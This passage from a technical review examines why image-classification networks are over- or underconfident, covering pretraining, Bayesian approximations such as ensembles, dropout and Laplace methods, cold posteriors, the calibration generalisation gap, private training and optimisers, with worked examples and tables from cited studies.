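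Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they did not isolate the cause. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on four medical datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. When they corrupted the images in the skin-lesion dataset, ECE rose along with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. This suggests that the newer networks' earlier apparent robustness came from training, and Hekler and colleagues attribute it to extensive pretraining on similar images. Architecture still seemed to matter, because the two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four medical datasets, which is the reverse of the ranking that Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet.

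### What pretraining might be doing

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including mammograms, retinal photographs and pictures from wildlife cameras. Some started from random weights and others from large pretrained networks, such as CLIP and DINOv2. The pretrained networks were better calibrated, both on images from the original source and under distribution shift. A further experiment that varied network size indicated that the benefit came from pretraining rather than from the pretrained networks' larger size.

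This need not contradict Minderer and colleagues' finding that more pretraining data made no difference, because the two studies compared different amounts of data. Every BiT network trained on at least 1.3 million ImageNet images, so even the one with the least pretraining had plenty of relevant data. The networks that Roschewitz and colleagues started from random weights had only the images for their own task. Minderer and colleagues also report their clearest figures after temperature scaling, which would hide any effect of pretraining on average overconfidence.

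Pretraining may improve calibration because it reduces a network's need to memorise. A network that already has useful features can learn a new task with brief fine-tuning, which may end before it has fitted every training label or before its margins have grown large. If so, the memorisation view predicts the good calibration of large pretrained networks, which have enough weights to memorise the training set but may not have done so.

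The overconfident CLIP networks are difficult to explain on this reading, because they never trained on ImageNet's labels and so cannot have memorised them. But they were doing a task they had not trained for, which can itself cause overconfidence. You can't tell from test accuracy and ECE alone whether the well-calibrated networks had memorised their training labels, so a later section also uses those networks' training errors to test the idea.

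## The view that one network cannot show how uncertain its weights are

Bayesian statisticians object to using only the one set of weights that training happens to produce, because many other sets fit the training data equally well and give different answers on new inputs. Ignoring these other sets understates the epistemic uncertainty, even if the logits have not grown too large.

A curve $a + bx + cx^2$ that must equal 1 at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ could be the flat line $y = 1$, but it could also be $y = 1 + t(1 - x^2)$ for any number $t$. These curves all agree at the two training points, but they differ from the flat line by $t$ at $x = 0$ and by $8t$ at $x = 3$. Someone who reports only the flat line predicts 1 at $x = 3$ without showing that the data allow any value there.

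Gawlikowski and colleagues point out that training real networks also leads to different solutions, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the training images, and that these solutions can give very different predictions for the same image.

### Averaging over the weights

A Bayesian starts with a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which favours weights that assign high probability to the training labels:

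$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Minus the logarithm of the right-hand side is the total cross-entropy plus a penalty that comes from the prior. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, that penalty is weight decay. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore looks for the single most probable setting of the weights. The Bayesian prediction averages over all of them instead, each weighted by its posterior probability:

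$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

If the prior and the model are right, this average is calibrated, meaning that over many datasets drawn from the assumed model, events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. Predictions from the single most probable setting lack this guarantee. But nobody knows the right prior for millions of weights or can compute the integral exactly for a large network. Practical methods replace the integral with an average of the predictions from $S$ settings, $\bar p = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s$, and differ in how they find the settings.

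With the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ as the measure of uncertainty, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s) + I$$

The first part is the average entropy of the separate predictions, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is zero when all the weight settings give the same probabilities, and researchers usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. These interpretations are unreliable for networks that memorise. If each network assigns nearly all its probability to one label for an ambiguous photograph, the average entropy is close to zero even though the uncertainty is aleatoric.

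### Deep ensembles

The simplest way to get several settings of the weights is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed this as an alternative to Bayesian methods in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Their method trains about five networks of the same design on the whole training set, each from a different random start and with the images in a different order, and averages their probabilities. As an optional step, they also trained on slightly altered inputs to smooth the predictions.

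Suppose five networks see a photograph that could be a cat or a dog. Three give cat a probability of 0.99, and two give dog 0.99. The average for cat is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.99 + 2 \times 0.01}{5} = 0.598$$

so five networks that are each almost certain combine into one that is barely better than undecided. The total entropy is 0.674, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two classes. The average entropy is only 0.056, and the mutual information makes up the other 0.618. If all five had given cat 0.598, the average and the total entropy would have been the same but the mutual information would have been zero.

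It matters that the ensemble averages probabilities. Averaging the logits of the same five networks would give cat 0.71.

Averaging can lower confidence but never raise it above the average confidence of the members:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_{s,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \max_k p_{s,k}$$

The two sides are equal when all the networks predict the same class, so if they all make the same mistake with 99% confidence, the ensemble makes it with 99% confidence too. A similar inequality holds for cross-entropy. If the photograph shows a dog, the five networks have an average loss of 2.77, but the loss of the averaged probabilities is 0.91. If it shows a cat, the two losses are 1.85 and 0.51.

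Averaging the predictions of several networks usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence, even when the networks are not overconfident. An ensemble of perfectly calibrated networks will therefore usually be underconfident. Ensembling improves calibration in practice because the individual networks start out overconfident.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet. On ImageNet, going from one network to five cut the error from about 22% to 19% and the cross-entropy from 0.96 to 0.81. They also showed letters to networks trained only on digits, and the entropy of the predictions rose as they added networks. An ensemble of five needs five times the training, storage and computation of a single network. Nothing in the method ensures that training finds solutions in proportion to their posterior probability, so an ensemble is at best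 a rough approximation to the Bayesian average. A later section covers whether disagreement among the networks is a good measure of uncertainty.

### Dropout at test time

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, used a single trained network. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran each input through the network many times with different units missing, and averaged the probabilities. They proved that training with dropout and weight decay approximately fits a distribution over weights to the posterior of a related Bayesian model, a deep Gaussian process.

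If a two-class network's logit of 2 comes from a single unit, its confidence without dropout is 0.88. Suppose dropout switches that unit off half the time and doubles its output the rest of the time, so that the average logit stays at 2. Half the passes then give a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5, while the others give a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.98. Averaging these probabilities lowers the confidence to 0.74.

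In this example, the logit jumps between 0 and 4 whether the network learned that weight from ten examples or ten million. This is a weakness, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate. With a fixed dropout rate, much of the spread depends on the rate an engineer chose in advance.

### The Laplace approximation

A third method starts from a trained network with weights $w^*$ and asks how far the weights could move before they fitted the data noticeably worse. If $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero, so close to $w^*$ the loss is approximately quadratic. A quadratic log-probability belongs to a Gaussian, which gives

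$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(w^*, (\alpha I + G)^{-1}\bigr), \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight decay strength, $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits for training example $i$ with respect to the weights, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those logits. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where moving the weights would change the training loss a lot and wide in the others.

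For two classes, $H_i$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the label. At $p = 0.7$ that is 0.21, but at $p = 0.9999$ it is 0.0001. A training example that the network predicts with near certainty therefore hardly constrains the weights, so a network that has memorised its training set with large margins gets a wide Gaussian.

To make a prediction, treat the logit of a new input as Gaussian, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average probability is then approximately

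$$s\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the logistic curve. A logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 if $v$ is zero, 0.86 if it is 10, and 0.65 if it is 100.

The obstacle is the size of $G$, which has $10^{14}$ entries for a network with ten million weights. Engineers therefore keep only its diagonal or a few blocks, or they apply the method to the last layer alone and treat all the earlier weights as known.

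### Confidence far from the training data

Even the last-layer version changes how a network behaves on inputs unlike anything in its training set. A network of rectified linear units computes a function made of linear pieces. If you multiply an input by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays within one piece, where the logits grow in proportion to the input. The confidence then goes to 1 unless the top logits grow at exactly the same rate. This happens in directions where the network has seen no data, and it doesn't depend on memorisation.

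In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved for two classes that a Gaussian over the last layer prevents this. Write $\phi$ for the features that reach the last layer, $\mu$ for the mean of its weights and $\Sigma$ for their covariance. The mean logit $\mu \cdot \phi$ is at most $\|\mu\|\,\|\phi\|$ in size. Its variance $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}\|\phi\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the variance in the direction where the weights vary least. Put both into the formula for the average probability, and the length of $\phi$ cancels:

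$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; s\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

The bound is below 1 and holds however far away the input is, because the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance.

With a single feature one can see why. Suppose its weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Feature value | Logit at the mean weight | Confidence, mean weight only | Confidence, averaged |
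|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.83 |

A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation falls below zero 16% of the time. Therefore, about 84% of the plausible weights are completely certain of one class far from the data, and 16% are completely certain of the other. The exact average probability of the first class is 0.84, slightly above the approximation in the table.

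The guarantee can be very weak. If $\mu$ has a length of 5 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.1, the bound differs from 1 only in the eleventh decimal place. More training data usually shrinks $\Sigma$, which loosens the bound. Photographs also have a limited range of pixel values, so no real image lies arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem does not show that a network will be calibrated on new images from the original source, where most of the overconfidence described in the earlier sections occurs.

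### Varying only what the training data leave open

Approximate posteriors often predict less accurately than the single network they start from. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) attribute this to the shape of the Gaussian. In the example of the two points, the curve can change and still pass through both points as long as $c$ falls by as much as $a$ rises. A Gaussian that keeps only the diagonal varies $a$ and $c$ independently, so nearly all its curves miss the training points. Miani, Roy and Hauberg prove that, for a linearised network, even the full Laplace Gaussian allows some variation in the predictions on training examples.

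They correct this by allowing only weight changes that leave every training prediction as it was. If $J$ stacks the slopes $J_i$ of all the training examples, these changes are the directions $v$ with $Jv = 0$, the null space of $J$. The new posterior is a Gaussian with equal width in all of these directions and none in any other. The training predictions stay exactly fixed only in a linear approximation of the network around $w^*$, which Miani and colleagues also use to make the predictions.

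To draw a sample, they start with a random change to the weights and remove the part that would alter the training predictions. Doing this in one step for CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and ten logits each, would mean inverting a matrix with 500,000 rows. They go through the images in batches of 16 instead, which requires matrices with only 160 rows. For a batch with slopes $M$, the step is

$$v \leftarrow v - M^\top (M M^\top)^{-1} M v$$

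Correcting for one batch partly undoes the correction for the previous one, so the algorithm cycles through the batches repeatedly, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per cycle. In the two-point example, the algorithm starts with a change of $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(a, b, c)$ and corrects it for each point in turn. The change is $(0.44, 0.11, -0.56)$ after one cycle and $(0.494, 0.012, -0.506)$ after two. It converges to $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$, which adds $0.5(1-x^2)$ to the curve without changing its value at either training point.

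A variant that needs less compute preserves only the loss on each training image, not all ten logits, so a network's probabilities can shift among the wrong classes. The table uses held-out CIFAR-10 images to compare both variants with other methods that start from one trained ResNet. One of these, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to weights collected during further training.

| Method | Average confidence | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
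|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.952 | 0.894 | 0.422 |
| Null-space posterior | 0.952 | 0.894 | 0.422 |
| Loss-preserving variant | 0.701 | 0.855 | 2.643 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.406 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.934 | 0.872 | 0.465 |
| SWAG | 0.914 | 0.865 | 0.445 |

The null-space posterior avoids the loss of accuracy but leaves the overconfidence of about six points unchanged. This is to be expected, because the method is designed to keep the network's certainty about its training images, and held-out images from the same source resemble them. If the network has memorised a wrong label, every sample from the posterior keeps that label too. Miani and colleagues intend the method for data with little noise and leave its use on noisy data as an open question.

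The loss-preserving variant overcorrects, leaving confidence 15 points below accuracy. Miani and colleagues describe it as better calibrated, but its cross-entropy is worse than 2.30, the score of a network that gives every class a 10% probability. The two Laplace versions and SWAG reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy by a point at most, and the diagonal version slightly widens it.

The method does better at detecting images that don't belong to the task. Miani and colleagues ranked images by how much their logits varied between samples and measured the AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image ranks above a random familiar one. For networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUC rose from 0.71 with the single network's confidence to 0.86 with the null-space posterior and 0.91 with the variant. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it rose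 only from 0.874 to 0.881. In a harder test, they removed all the bald people from a set of celebrity portraits before training. The AUC for detecting bald people was 0.71 with ten separately trained networks and 0.81 with the null-space posterior.

The variant was also applied to a transformer with 28 million weights, trained on ImageNet. That network was underconfident to begin with, at 63% confidence and 73% accuracy. ECE fell from 0.136 to 0.107, but accuracy also fell by one percentage point and cross-entropy rose from 1.36 to 1.43.

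They estimate that each sample takes as long as one training pass for every round of the algorithm. The CIFAR-10 results used 30 samples of 1,000 rounds each, equivalent to 30,000 training passes. Training ten networks for 200 passes each would take 2,000. On ImageNet they used five samples and stopped after 15 rounds, which keeps the computation manageable but may leave the samples some distance from the null space.

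If all one wants is a score for each input, there is no need to draw samples. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, compute the variance directly. Their algorithm finds the $k$ directions in which the weights most affect the training predictions and treats all the others as free. For a new input with slopes $J(x)$, the score is

$$\|J(x)\|^2 - \|J(x)U\|^2$$

where the columns of $U$ are the $k$ directions. The first term is the total sensitivity of the logits to the weights, and the second is the part that the training data pin down. Storing $U$ would take $k$ times the memory of the network, so the algorithm compresses each direction with a random projection as soon as it finds it. The required size of the compressed vectors grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. Finding the directions takes $k$ passes through the training data.

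When memory was limited to three copies of the network, the score mostly beat the alternatives on larger networks, but its results were uneven. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.46 for an ensemble, but its AUC for CIFAR-100 images was 0.54, barely above chance. For a small perceptron trained on digits, its AUC for pictures of clothing was 0.26, meaning that clothing usually ranked as more familiar than digits, whereas an ensemble reached 0.94. For a transformer with 200 million weights, the AUC on eight held-out ImageNet classes ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes. These figures measure only how well inputs were ranked, not calibration.

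*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the restriction by letting the weights vary both in directions that change training predictions and in directions that don't, with a separate amount of variation for each. This could in principle lower confidence on familiar images too, which the null-space posterior cannot do.

### Cold posteriors

The main objection to the Bayesian view is that the posterior often predicts better when researchers raise it to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a temperature below 1. This changes the probabilities of the weights, whereas temperature scaling changes those of the classes. If one setting of the weights has a posterior probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to 0.98 and 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, only the most probable setting is left, and the Bayesian average becomes a single network.

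Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled weights for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a network that classified film reviews. The averaged predictions of the sampled networks were worse than those of an ordinarily trained network at temperature $T = 1$, which gives the true posterior, but better at temperatures far below 1. If the prior and the model were right, lowering the temperature should not help, so something in the calculation must be wrong.

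*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) suggests that the cold posterior effect comes from how the labels were collected. The people who assembled CIFAR-10 threw out unclear images, so the remaining labels are more reliable than one person's opinion. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if three people independently give it the same label. If each would say "cat" with probability $p$, the agreed label has probability $p^3$ and log-probability $3\log p$, but the standard calculation uses $\log p$. Lowering the temperature to a third supplies the missing factor of three, though it also changes the effect of the prior. If this explanation is right, the cold posterior is closer to the correct one, and the usual posterior is too uncertain about clean labels.

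Data augmentation is another possible explanation for the benefit of cooling. A network trained on shifted and flipped copies sees far more than 50,000 different images, but the formula still uses 50,000 as the number of examples. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used hundreds of processors to sample the posterior much more exactly. Without augmentation, they found little or no benefit from cooling, and their averages were more accurate than deep ensembles on held-out data. This is strong evidence that augmentation accounts for much of the effect in those networks. Aitchison's explanation could still hold for others, because curation and augmentation can both make the standard posterior too wide.

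The evidence about the prior is mixed. The usual Gaussian prior treats all weights as independent, but trained weights are not. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) tested priors modelled on the weights of trained networks. These reduced the effect in multilayer perceptrons but slightly increased it in ResNets.

Under each explanation, the principle of averaging holds only if the standard prior or the standard likelihood is dropped, and calibration is then no longer guaranteed. Someone who doesn't know how a dataset was curated can't work out the right temperature and has to choose it by testing on held-out data.

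## Does overconfidence follow the gap between training and test error?

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, propose that a network's generalisation gap, which is how much more accurate it is on its training images than on new ones, limits how overconfident it can be. Memorisation, limited data and architecture can all affect this gap. If they are right, a network with a small gap is well calibrated whatever its size or design, and the rival explanations of overconfidence are partly about what widens the gap.

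### Splitting the test ECE

Their starting point is an inequality that holds for any network:

$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

The last term is the calibration gap. Carrell and colleagues claim that when networks are trained with cross-entropy, training ECE stays close to zero throughout training, even while the network still gets many training images wrong. They also claim that the calibration gap is no larger than the generalisation gap. Together, these claims imply that test ECE is at most about as large as the generalisation gap.

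The second claim is easier to understand in terms of average confidence. A network's overconfidence on test images is its average confidence there minus its accuracy there, which is the sum of three differences:

$$(\text{conf}_{\text{test}} - \text{conf}_{\text{train}}) + (\text{conf}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{train}}) + (\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}})$$

The first difference is usually negative, because networks tend to be less sure about new images. The second is close to zero if the network is calibrated on its training images, and the third is the generalisation gap. Suppose a network is right on all its training images, with a confidence of 99.9%, and on 85% of new ones. If its confidence on new images stays at 99.9%, it is overconfident by 14.9 points, almost the whole gap, but if its confidence drops to 90%, it is overconfident by only 5 points.

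### Reused images and fresh ones

To test the claims, Carrell and colleagues needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they used CIFAR-5m, which has about six million synthetic images made by a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by another large network. Most of the experiments used only cars and trucks. One small Vision Transformer trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 passes, while another of the same design got new images in each pass, about a million in all. Neither used pretraining or data augmentation.

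The two networks' test ECEs were similar until about batch 500. At batch 608, the network trained on reused images still got more than 20% of test images wrong, but its training and test ECE were both below 0.05. By batch 992, it gave most of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more, and its test ECE was rising although its test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The network trained on fresh images ended with a test ECE near zero. Both networks had the same architecture and number of weights, so neither can explain the difference.

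High test error alone can't explain overconfidence either. Carrell and colleagues trained eight networks on between 500 and 10,000 reused images, and those with a higher final test error also had a higher ECE. The network trained on fresh images had equally high test errors earlier in its training, but its ECE was then about 0.05 or lower.

They then trained six kinds of network on reused images, including ResNets, MLP-Mixers and AlexNet. The calibration gap stayed below the generalisation gap throughout training in all of them. Experiments with all ten classes and 25,000 images gave similar results.

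This is good evidence, but part of it follows from arithmetic. Once a network has memorised its training set with high confidence, its training ECE must be close to zero. Its generalisation gap then equals its test error, and its average confidence on new data can't exceed its accuracy by more than that. The claims are only informative about networks that still make training errors or are underconfident. Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim is universally true, and that they can't yet define the "most" settings in which they expect the claims to hold.

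The labels in CIFAR-5m also come from a neural network rather than from people. If that network always gives the same image the same label, the data has little aleatoric uncertainty. The experiment therefore can't show how much overconfidence comes from ambiguous images that have only one recorded label.

### Why training ECE is usually low

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the first claim. If a network's predictions of 0.9 were right only 80% of the time on the training data, replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the training loss. A deep network can compute such a correction in its own layers, so training has probably already made it.

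For two classes and squared error, they prove that the square of the smooth calibration error is at most the amount by which a correction to the predicted probabilities could lower the loss. The correction may depend only on the predicted probability and must change gradually with it. If no such correction lowers the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result to more than two classes.

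Logistic regression can fail this condition even with unlimited data. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, the first class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A logistic curve can't follow these steps, so its probabilities are wrong. A network with more layers could follow the steps closely.

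The first claim also depends on the loss. Morosini and colleagues trained small networks with squared error on the logits, which is lowest when the correct class has a logit of 1 and the other nine have 0. Softmax then gives the correct class a confidence of $e/(e+9)$, or 23%. A network that fitted every image perfectly would have 100% training accuracy but only 23% confidence, which is a training ECE of 0.77. Their networks were severely underconfident. Memorisation leads to overconfidence only with a loss that keeps falling as the correct class's logit grows, as cross-entropy does.

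### Reconciling the findings of 2017 and 2021

Both groups use this account to explain why Guo and colleagues found overconfident networks and Minderer and colleagues found well-calibrated ones. The older networks made many passes over small datasets until they had memorised the data, so lowering the training loss no longer lowered the test loss. The newer ones trained on so many images that, according to Błasiok and colleagues, the two losses were practically the same.

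Experiments on real photographs support the first half of this explanation. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes. Its ECE on held-out images was lowest around pass 60 and then rose, while its accuracy improved only slightly. A Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

The second half is less certain, because neither group measured the training errors of Minderer and colleagues' networks. The larger Vision Transformer had a test error of 0.118 and an ECE of 0.017. For a small generalisation gap to explain that ECE, its training error would have to be about 0.10. But if it had memorised every training label, its gap would be 0.118 and the claims would still hold, since they set only an upper limit. Its low ECE therefore doesn't show that its gap was small. The CLIP networks can't be included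 in this comparison because they have no training error on ImageNet.

A larger gap between training and test error does not always mean a higher ECE. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a test error of 23% and an ECE of 0.092 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, its test error was 36% but its ECE was only 0.055. Unless its training error was also much higher on Tiny-ImageNet, the gap was larger there, even though the network was better calibrated.

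The limited-data view is consistent with this account. In Bai and colleagues' simulation, with 2,000 examples and 100 inputs, the classifier can't memorise its labels but fits some of their noise. If the true weight vector has a length of 1, the theory implies a generalisation gap of roughly four points and average overconfidence of about the same size. A gap can therefore occur without memorisation, though memorisation makes the gap equal to the full test error.

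Architecture could still affect overconfidence in two ways. One design may generalise better than another and so have a smaller gap, or its confidence may fall further on new images when the gap is the same. The second effect could explain why families of networks with similar accuracy differ in overconfidence.

### Calibration and stable training

One way to guarantee a small calibration gap is to make training stable, so that no single example has much influence on the result. Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, does this by adding randomness to training. Its parameter $\epsilon$ limits how much replacing one example can change the probability of any outcome, and smaller values give more protection. The usual definition also allows a tiny probability of failure, which the formulas below omit.

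Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, derive a bound on the calibration gap in three steps:

1. If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter $\epsilon$, replacing one example changes the probability of any set of trained networks by at most $\delta = (e^\epsilon - 1)/(e^\epsilon + 1)$.
2. A training example and a new example come from the same source, so swapping them hardly changes the trained network. With at least $2/\delta^2$ training examples, the average of any measurement between 0 and 1 therefore differs between training data and new data by at most $4\delta$ in expectation.
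3. Binned calibration error adds up one such difference per bin. With bins of width $\tau$, the expected calibration gap is at most $4\delta/\tau$.

In practice the guarantee is very weak. With ten bins, limiting the calibration gap to 0.05 requires a $\delta$ of 0.00125, and therefore an $\epsilon$ of 0.0025 and at least 1.28 million training examples. At $\epsilon = 8$, which researchers do use, $\delta$ is 0.999 and the bound is useless. Other bounds replace privacy with measures of how strongly the trained network depends on its training data. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a form of mutual information, and *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) uses the distance between the distribution of trained weights and a distribution fixed before training.

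Private training can keep the calibration gap small even where the theory gives no guarantee, but the network may still be badly calibrated. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether a sentence answers a question. After private training at $\epsilon = 8$, its ECE was high on both training and test data, and the two values were close. Its test accuracy was 85.0% and its test ECE was 0.149, so its average confidence was almost 100%. Ordinary training gave 91.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.028. The private network is a clear exception to the first claim of Carrell and colleagues, and shows that a small generalisation gap is not enough for good calibration.

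The main cause seems to be gradient clipping, which private training uses to limit how strongly each example can pull on the weights. Suppose a two-class network gives every training example a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90 out of 100. In ordinary training, each correct example pulls the confidence up with a force of 0.1 and each wrong one pulls it down with a force of 0.9. Both totals are 9, so the confidence doesn't change. If clipping limits every pull to 0.1, the wrong examples have a total force of only 1, and the confidence rises to 0.989 before the forces balance again. When Zhang, Li and colleagues removed the clipping but kept the random noise, ECE fell sharply and accuracy rose.

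### Curvature, margins and Muon

When Morosini and colleagues trained their perceptron on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, its training ECE rose and fell with the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. This seems at first to contradict the claim that training ECE stays near zero. The next table gives the correlation during training between ECE and the curvature in the steepest direction, averaged over four learning rates.

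| Training algorithm | Training ECE and curvature | Test ECE and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

SAM searches for weights that keep the loss low even when changed slightly, and AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

Curvature probably does not cause the training ECE. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary training did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar height. BulkSGD, which removes the most sharply curved directions from each training step, had a lower peak in training ECE even though its curvature reached the thousands.

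Morosini and colleagues use the margins to explain both ECE and curvature. For an image whose label has probability $p_y$ and margin $m$, the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is at most $1 - p_y$, which is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$ for $K$ classes. Averaging over the images gives the upper bound on ECE from the section on memorisation, $(K-1)Q$, where $Q$ is the average of $e^{-m}$. The curvature is at most $2C^2(K-1)Q$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. Both bounds shrink to zero as the training margins grow.

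The first bound is useless on test images for the networks in their experiments, because misclassified examples keep $Q$ high. With ten classes, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible ECE, once the test error is above 11%, and all their ResNets had test errors of about 14% or more.

Differences between the experiments explain most of the apparent conflict with Carrell and colleagues. They describe an ECE below 0.05 as small, so a modest rise and fall would fit their claim. They also trained their transformers with small steps, whereas the perceptron reached a stage where its steps were large relative to the curvature of the loss, so training could oscillate. A simple correction to its predictions might still have lowered the loss at that stage, and if so, the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues allows a higher training ECE. The studies agree that training ECE approaches zero once the network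 has memorised its training set, and that good calibration on training data need not carry over to new images.

Muon's near-zero training ECE and high test ECE in the perceptron experiments don't mean that it is worse than other algorithms in general. With a 20-layer ResNet, its test ECE was about the same as AdamW's (0.065 against 0.061). In *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), which used carefully tuned settings and a different convolutional network, Muon had higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than AdamW and lower test cross-entropy (0.387 against 0.430).

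### Changing calibration without changing the gap much

The two penalties that Morosini and colleagues used to discourage fragile margins are part of a loss called CalMO:

$$\text{cross-entropy} + 0.5\, D\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\bigr) + 0.01\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2$$

Here $x'$ is a slightly altered copy of the image $x$, chosen to maximise the loss, and $D$ measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between $x$ and $x'$. The last term penalises margins that change quickly when the image changes. The table shows results for ResNets trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

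| Training algorithm | Loss | Generalisation gap | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | Cross-entropy | 0.248 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| | CalMO | 0.199 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | Cross-entropy | 0.193 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| | CalMO | 0.168 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| Muon | Cross-entropy | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.065 |
| | CalMO | 0.182 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| SAM | Cross-entropy | 0.150 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
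| | CalMO | 0.148 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

The calibration gap is smaller than the generalisation gap in every row, as Carrell and colleagues would predict. With ordinary cross-entropy, the algorithm with the largest generalisation gap also had the highest test ECE, and the one with the smallest gap had the lowest. But with Muon, CalMO cut the test ECE by 0.046 while narrowing the generalisation gap by only 0.010. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on test images fell from about 87% to 84%, which accounts for most of the reduction in ECE.

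These comparisons are rough. The test figures come from the point in each run where the network did best on held-out images, but the training figures may come from a later point, when the network had memorised more. If so, the true generalisation gaps are smaller. The improvement with SAM is also within the variation between runs.

CalMO's advantage depends on the training algorithm. With Muon, neither penalty alone brought the ECE below 0.046, but the two together brought it to 0.019. With stochastic gradient descent, an existing method called focal loss did better, with an ECE of 0.029 against CalMO's 0.056.

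### An experiment that would separate the causes

Carrell and colleagues' main comparison changed two things at once. The network with reused images was trained on each image 100 times, but on a hundredth as many different images as the other network. CIFAR-5m is large enough for a better test, which would vary reuse, model size and label noise one at a time and record the error, ECE and average confidence on both training and test images.

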